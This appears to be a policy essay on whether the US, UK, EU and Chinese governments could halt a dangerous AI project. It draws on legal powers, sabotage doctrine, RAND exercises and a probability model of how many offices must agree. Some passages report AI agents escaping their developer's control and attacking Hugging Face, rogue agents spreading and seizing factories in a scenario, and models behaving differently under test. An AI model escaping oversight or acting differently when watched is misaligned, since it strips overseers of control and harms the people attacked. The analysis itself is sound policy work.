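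In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called similar powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, says the government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or developers built it elsewhere. This is a good argument about a model on servers in Virginia, but a weak one about a model attacking hospitals from a data centre in Slough, because switching off those machines could do a great deal to stop the attack.

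### What the AI Security Institute can order

Britain's AI Security Institute cannot issue orders. It has more than 100 technical specialists and has tested many leading models before release, but it has no legal right to inspect them, so access has to be negotiated. The AI minister told Parliament in October that the government had been working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the newest models (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

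Several peers tried to change this. A UK Parliament amendment list includes a proposed clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the institute. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that Lord Tarassenko, citing the Hugging Face attack, sought to establish the institute in law. The government instead tabled its own AI clause in October.

Critics disagree about how strong that clause is. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) warns that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refused. A developer could be covered merely because a British energy company used its model. In *Cyber security*, written after MPs debated the clause, Miller considers it far too weak. He says it would let the government gather information once an incident has resulted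 from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that the minister could not give an MP an example of what it would cover.

Both critics may be partly right, because the clause could reach companies far outside Britain and still apply to very few events. Neither critic describes a power to halt a model. Ministers might learn more about an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but they would still need another law or the company's cooperation to stop the next one.

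For now, the UK government mostly asks AI companies to cooperate. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always remain in control of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks and asked companies to work with the institute. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which should at least clarify who would decide in an emergency.

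### China's regulators and the Party

China has more ways to stop an AI service than the EU or Britain, and it has used them. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, so the same officials can issue a government order and carry out a Party decision.

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules and can have foreign services blocked. The rules mainly address political content, and they exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the Chinese public.

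China's Ministry of Commerce controls technology exports, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) runs the security review of foreign investments, and the Ministry of State Security handles espionage. Xi Jinping chairs the Communist Party's National Security Commission. A company would be unlikely to challenge an instruction from any of these bodies in court.

In February 2023, Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. Its uncensored answers had reportedly alarmed the authorities. The ride-hailing company Didi is a stronger example of action on national security grounds. In July 2021, days after Didi sold shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app. Existing customers could still order cars, but Didi could not register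 new customers until January 2023.

In April 2026 the state planning agency also prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that Chinese founders had started and then moved to Singapore, and told the companies to undo the deal. Meta had agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and the Ministry of Commerce had said in January that it would examine the deal. The order was close to the opposite of a shutdown, because Beijing was worried about losing the technology.

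China has shown that it will stop AI services and deals to protect its censorship, data and technology. There is much less evidence of how it would respond to a danger from a model itself. None of these cases involved a model that officials thought was out of its developer's control.

### Whether a one-party state acts as one

One-party rule would in some ways make it easier for China to stop a dangerous project. Xi doesn't face a hostile Congress or an independent Supreme Court, and once he has decided, officials below him have strong reasons to obey.

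But they often bargain before he decides, as Allison's account of Washington would predict. Scholars of Chinese politics call this "fragmented authoritarianism", meaning that ministries and local governments compete within a system that allows no open opposition. In April 2023, for example, the Cyberspace Administration published strict draft rules for chatbots that would have required companies to ensure that training data was true and accurate. Seven agencies, including the planning agency and the science ministry, issued the final version in July. It only required companies to take effective measures to improve the data, added promises to support the industry, and exempted research. Trump's testing order also became weaker between draft and signature, though in Washington much of the argument reached the press.

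Local governments are another complication. Many of them subsidise AI companies and data centres, and an official who has promoted a local company may not want to report that its model is out of control. Local officials in Wuhan made it harder for national leaders to learn about a new virus in early 2020. In the first days of the year, police there reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about it. Once the national leaders had decided to act, the state moved forcefully, sealing off the city of 11 million people on 23 January.

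Even a decision by Xi would not recall every Chinese model, because DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the weights of many of theirs.

| Who could order a halt | On what ground | Used on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Breach of the AI Act, or systemic risk | No public recall of a model |
| EU member states | National security, data protection and other national law | Italy halted ChatGPT and DeepSeek over privacy |
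| UK ministers, under the 2021 Act | A deal that threatens national security | Only on deals, including one for vision-sensing technology |
| UK ministers, under the 2004 Act | An emergency that threatens serious damage | Never used for anything |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Breach of content, data or security rules | Services blocked or suspended, mainly over content |
| China's planning agency | A foreign investment that threatens national security | Meta's purchase of Manus |

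### Stopping a project in another country

A government that fears an AI project abroad can block the project's products at home and ask the host government to act. If that fails, it might try to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep any great power from rushing to build superintelligence. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

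Hendrycks argued in a podcast interview that countries would want to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether or not it was safe (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). Suppose a country has an AI as good as a leading AI researcher. The country could run 100,000 copies, each working far faster than a person, and perhaps reach superintelligence within a year. If it lost control of the superintelligence, every other country would be in danger. If it kept control, it might learn to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles, leaving them unable to deter an attack.

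Rival governments would begin by spying on the project. Hendrycks thinks that China could learn most of what American laboratories are doing by hacking their workplace chat. If a project came too close to superintelligence, a rival could disable the power plant that supplied its data centre, and Hendrycks thinks missile strikes would be unnecessary. He wants countries to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on the power supply would hurt fewer people. He doesn't expect rivals to sabotage a model whose only danger is that it could help make biological weapons, since the great powers share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists.

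Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, doubt that rivals would see enough to know when to act. The Hugging Face attack supports this doubt. A spy reading OpenAI's internal messages in early July 2026 would have learned that staff were repairing a server, because even the managers did not yet know that hundreds of agents were working together. It is also unclear when a rival should act, because AI systems take over research gradually and no single day marks the start of the dangerous part, as a missile launch would. Rivals could agree in advance on which AI abilities would justify action, but they would then have to trust each other's tests.

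Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. The developer could restart from a saved copy in another data centre, and a government that had suffered one attack would hide and protect the next site. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and some historians think the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to build a bomb in secret.

The main disagreement is over whether sabotage would remain limited. Hendrycks points out that China and the United States don't take down each other's power grids, because each knows that the other could retaliate. This shows that deterrence can work in cyberspace, but it also counts against his proposal, because China would have to persuade Washington that it would attack a power plant in Texas, which is the kind of attack both countries now avoid. He was describing how governments might think later and did not claim that China already thought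 this way. His argument explains well why a rival would want to stop a project, but it is much less convincing about whether the rival could do so without starting a war.

### The allies who lost access in June

America's allies faced a different problem in June 2026, when Washington stopped two models that they wanted to keep. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its launch, but Lutnick's letter covered foreign persons everywhere. It gave allies no general exemption and no extra time, even if they had helped with testing.

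Allied governments had no formal way to object. They could ask Washington for a licence or a change of policy, but the lawsuit came from an American customer. When Lutnick eased the order in late June, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Allied operators of power grids and banks therefore had to wait longer for a tool that could find flaws in their software.

In Rasser's judgement, allies increasingly see American export controls as weapons and are "routing around the United States", though he gives no figures for how many customers left because of the June order. Customers do have an incentive to leave, because a European bank that relies on one American model for its security now has to plan for losing it in an afternoon.

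Changing supplier would be difficult. Smith notes that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Buying from a Chinese company would expose Britain to decisions made in Beijing. Downloading open weights would protect users from a sudden cut-off, but it would make it harder for their own government to recall a dangerous model.

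Rasser proposes that the United States and its allies recognise each other's security evaluations, starting with the ten governments in an existing network of AI testing bodies. Allies would learn more about the models they use, and companies would avoid repeating the same tests in every country. But sharing evaluations would not by itself give the British or French government a say in an American order. The US government would have to promise to consult them before cutting off their users, and on 12 June it gave even Anthropic only a few hours' notice.

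## Whether a government would act

In June 2026 the US government took two finished models offline because it feared hackers and foreign spies. It is harder to say whether it would stop a project that was dangerous in some other way, or whether another government would. The argument that a government would act rests on six premises:

1. The government learns of the danger in time.
2. Its leaders judge the danger serious.
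3. Some office has a power it can use.
4. The leaders accept the economic and strategic cost.
5. They would rather stop the project than take it over.
6. The company obeys for long enough to remove the danger.

If one of these is false, the project probably continues unless the company stops it voluntarily.

### Noticing the danger and believing it

Officials may not learn of a danger in time because developers hold most of the evidence. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that detection depends on pre-release tests and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Even OpenAI, which had all its own logs, was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack.

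Governments do have other sources. Amazon told officials about Fable, and the FBI knew about the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Rivals, victims and some employees have good reasons to talk. These sources help with a model that outsiders can use or that has begun to attack them, but much less with a company like the one in Ohio, whose model no outsider has seen.

Officials who have the evidence may still disagree about whether they face an emergency. RAND found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Senior German, Dutch and French officials spent part of a simulated crisis debating what they were facing instead of responding to it (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

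A president may also reject the idea that a model could get out of control. On 14 September 2026 Trump phoned in to a conference where Jensen Huang of Nvidia was speaking and called the industry's warnings "a hoax", saying "The robots are not going to be taking over the world", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Mythos changed the Trump administration's mind about AI testing within weeks, because officials already feared hackers. An adviser who wanted Trump to stop a model that had escaped its developer's control would have to persuade him that models can escape, or describe the escape as a cyberattack. The second option might not be difficult, since the agents that escaped in July carried out a cyberattack.

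### Power and cost

No American statute clearly lets an official stop a domestic training run, which is a serious objection to the premise about legal power. But Trump seems to think he has enough power. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on 14 September (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He was overstating the law, but a President who believes he has that power is unlikely to hold back for lack of a statute. Even weak legal grounds can support a halt of a few weeks, so the gaps in the law are more likely to shorten a shutdown than to prevent it.

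The bigger obstacle is what the country would give up by acting, and American officials have talked about it openly. At a summit in Paris early in 2025, Vice President Vance said that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios. That May, he said "I don't know" about stepping in against an out-of-control AI when the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). His answer sounds more like uncertainty than the refusal that some people worried about AI took it to be, since he treated a pause as conceivable and said a matching pause in China would make it easier.

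In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. When a reporter then asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but did not say what kind. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because of competition with China and wanted companies to take the lead on safety. David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them.

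All these men were responding to proposals for a general slowdown or pause, but Trump seems to approve of orders against a single company. The Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He apparently meant this to show that a strong President was all the protection the country needed.

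Stopping one company for two weeks would hardly change the race with China, especially if its American rivals carried on. Stopping it for a year might, and stopping the whole industry certainly could. Share prices slipped on the morning of 14 September just because investors thought companies might build data centres more slowly. Officials would therefore find a short, narrow halt fairly easy to accept, but a loss of control may require a long one.

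Voters could make it easier for politicians to accept the downsides of a shutdown. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if AI developed more slowly. Neither survey included a question about shutting down a project, and some of the voters in November were probably concerned about the effect of data centres on their electricity bills. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

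### The pause on virus research

The US government has been willing to pause dangerous research before, despite its potential benefits. In gain-of-function research, scientists change a virus in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to learn which natural strains to watch for. On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for some of this work. The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more likely to spread through the air between mammals. Officials also asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily.

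The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health exempted ten of them over the next three years. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department published a procedure for reviewing such experiments.

The pause is good evidence that a government can act before a catastrophe. Officials gave up some useful science for three years even though none of the laboratory accidents had started an epidemic. But scientists with private or foreign money could carry on, as could anyone working on other viruses, such as Ebola. The pause also did nothing about viruses that laboratories had already altered or methods they had already published.

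The halt to the virology experiments was much easier to order than an AI shutdown would be, because the government was paying for the experiments and could stop them by withholding money. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so officials would have to forbid the work. AI companies can also afford far more lawyers and lobbyists than virologists can.

Scientists have sometimes paused research without being ordered to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The microbiologists, few of whom had investors waiting for a product, kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on safety guidelines.

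### Keeping the model, and keeping it off

Officials willing to stop a project might prefer to take it over instead. They would have little reason to do so if the model itself were out of control, because they would still have to switch the model off.

If officials order a halt, the company has to obey. Anthropic did so within hours, and most companies would, because a government can reach their offices, staff and bank accounts. Obeying for long enough would be harder, because a fault that arose in training might take months to understand. During those months the company would lose money, its lawyers would get a hearing, and its competitors would catch up.

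Some companies might not resist a halt very hard. In September Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which would be awkward for OpenAI's lawyers if the company later fought a halt. But he also wanted the government's help with international coordination, so he might be less willing to accept an order that stopped only OpenAI.

### What officials do in exercises

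Researchers can't test these premises in a real crisis, so some of them run exercises in which officials respond to an imaginary one. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of two-hour exercises called Day After AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people at every intellectual task. In the exercise about rogue AI agents, the players acted as the senior members of the National Security Council and recommended a response to the President.

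*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of that version. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who is responsible. After a week of game time, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. Of the 50 players across the four groups, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

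All four groups wanted to shut down the systems that might be infected, but they judged the government's ability to do so as poor. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, and they thought a shutdown would depend on the companies that made and ran the equipment.

Their recommendations also depended on who they thought was to blame. They wanted to deter further aggression, perhaps around Taiwan, if it was China, but they wanted China's help to contain a rogue AI if that was the culprit. They saw they could hardly do both, so while they were unsure they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

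These players were willing to switch things off once people had died. The scenario doesn't show whether they would have stopped a company's model because of a worrying test result, since the agents had already escaped when the game began.

Players were keener to build AI than to stop it when the scenario was about competition. In Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has reached AGI first and asks for government support. Over six runs, players often proposed more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

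RAND also ran ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. One of the main questions was whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). The capability players wanted most was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help against any virus, whether or not AI had helped design it.

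In the European exercises, 15 to 20 officials at a time played cabinet members whose government had funded the developer of a dangerous model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. As Shamir and colleagues explain, acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset, and the officials had no trustworthy assessment of the model except the developer's own. Halfway through, a rival published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the officials lost most of the influence they had gained by controlling the first one. The exercises support the worry that a public stake in an AI company would make a government slower to stop it.

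Another game, Intelligence Rising, is about a race between the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. It grew out of a role-play, described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), that was meant to help people spot critical decisions in advance. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years recalled that racing made the simulated world less stable, and that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. These are the facilitators' impressions, so they can't be used to estimate how often real governments would behave that way.

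RAND's exercises are not forecasts either. Girven, writing about 52 runs of the scenarios, says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". The organisers describe the danger to the players and give them possible responses, which makes the decision much easier than it would be in reality. Players don't risk losing an election or a fortune by recommending a shutdown, and they don't need Trump's approval. RAND also recruited partly among people already interested in AI. Smith and colleagues describe what the groups discussed without counting how many players favoured each option.

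The exercises are more informative about what goes wrong. If officials can't agree on what counts as an emergency even when the organisers have designed one for them, they would probably do worse in a real emergency.

### How many officials have to agree

Suppose three offices decide independently whether to halt a project, and each favours a halt with probability 0.4. If any one of them can order a halt alone, the chance that none does is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, so the chance of a halt is about 0.78. If all three must agree, the chance of a halt is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06. A halt is about 12 times as likely when one office is enough, even though the officials hold the same opinions in both cases.

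That is an advantage only if the halt is a good idea. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the person who thinks best of it decides whether it happens, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated its benefits. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) introduces the problem by comparing it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. The unilateralist's curse can arise even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*, a single magazine that could reveal how the bomb worked even though perhaps four governments knew and had each kept it secret.

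In this model, a step has a true value *V*, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*. The chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the step is a shutdown with a value of −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, each office has about a 16% chance of wrongly favouring the shutdown. If four offices can each order it alone, the chance that at least one does is about half.

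Giving every office a veto causes the opposite problem. If the shutdown has a value of +1 and all four offices must agree to it, they will fail to order it about half the time. The table gives the chance of a halt under three rules. The last two columns use the same assumptions about errors.

| How many of three offices must agree | Each favours a halt with probability 0.4 | The halt would do harm (*V* = −1) | The halt is justified (*V* = +1) |
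|---|---|---|---|
| One | 78% | 40% | Over 99% |
| Two | 35% | 7% | 93% |
| Three | 6% | Under 1% | 60% |

Majority voting produces few mistakes of either kind, and Bostrom and colleagues also find that it does well. The two mistakes may not be equally bad, though. A wrongful shutdown costs the company money and deprives customers of a tool they may need, as happened to the allied governments in June. It also makes people less likely to believe the next warning. But a company can switch a hosted model back on, while an escaped model may be impossible to recover. One sensible compromise would let a single office order a halt for a few days and require a majority to extend it.

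The figures are correct only if the three offices judge independently, which real officials seldom do. If all three rely on the same National Security Agency report and always reach the same view, the chance of a halt in the first column is 40% under any of the rules. In June, Lutnick could sign the order alone, but several other senior officials were also pressing Anthropic.

People can also adjust for the unilateralist's curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse matters much less for people who know how fallible they are. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the value of acting at 1 or more, rather than anything above zero. That is good advice for an official, but an ambitious one may not want to wait for stronger evidence.

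*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a general rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, since most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. They reply that people may better remember lone dissenters who were right than those who were wrong. A lone dissenter could be right whether they are an official who sees a danger or a developer who thinks a model is safe.

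The unilateralist's curse also applies to developers. If ten companies could each build a dangerous model, the most optimistic of them may go ahead even if the other nine refuse. A government can prevent this within its own borders by deciding for all of them. But the same problem then arises between countries, because the country most optimistic about the project is the most likely to allow it. Vance raised this problem when he wondered whether China would pause.

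### Multiplying the six premises

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives an estimate that depends mostly on guesses nobody can defend. If each premise has a probability of 0.9, the chance that a government stops the project is 53%. At 0.8 it is 26%, and at 0.7 it is 12%. Hardly anyone can tell whether the probability that a President would accept the downsides is 0.7 or 0.9.

Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if each one is the chance that a premise holds given that all the earlier ones do. People tend to forget this and guess too low, because the premises often hold or fail together. For example, a President who believes that a model might kill thousands of people will be more willing to accept the consequences of stopping it.

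Suppose that half of all dangerous projects cause a visible disaster while there is still time to stop them. After such a disaster each premise holds with probability 0.95, and without one each holds with probability 0.5. The average for each premise is 0.725, and multiplying that average across all six premises gives 15%. But the government would stop 74% of the projects that cause a disaster and 2% of those that don't, which comes to 38% overall. The difference between the two cases is more important than the average, because with these numbers whether the government stops a project depends almost entirely on whether the danger becomes visible in time.

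Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises can also give too low an estimate if someone splits a premise in two and guesses both halves too low. The estimate may also be too low because officials may get several chances to act, and a government that ignores a warning in May might act on another in July. However, it could be too high because the premises leave out the possibility that officials stop the wrong thing, for example by recalling a public model while the dangerous one keeps running inside the company.

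The list is more useful for finding the weak point in a particular case. In the Ohio example, government experts already know about the danger and believe it is real, and officials would gain little by taking over a model that nobody controls. The doubtful premises are that an office has a power it can use, that the President would accept a long halt, and that the company would obey until somebody found the fault.
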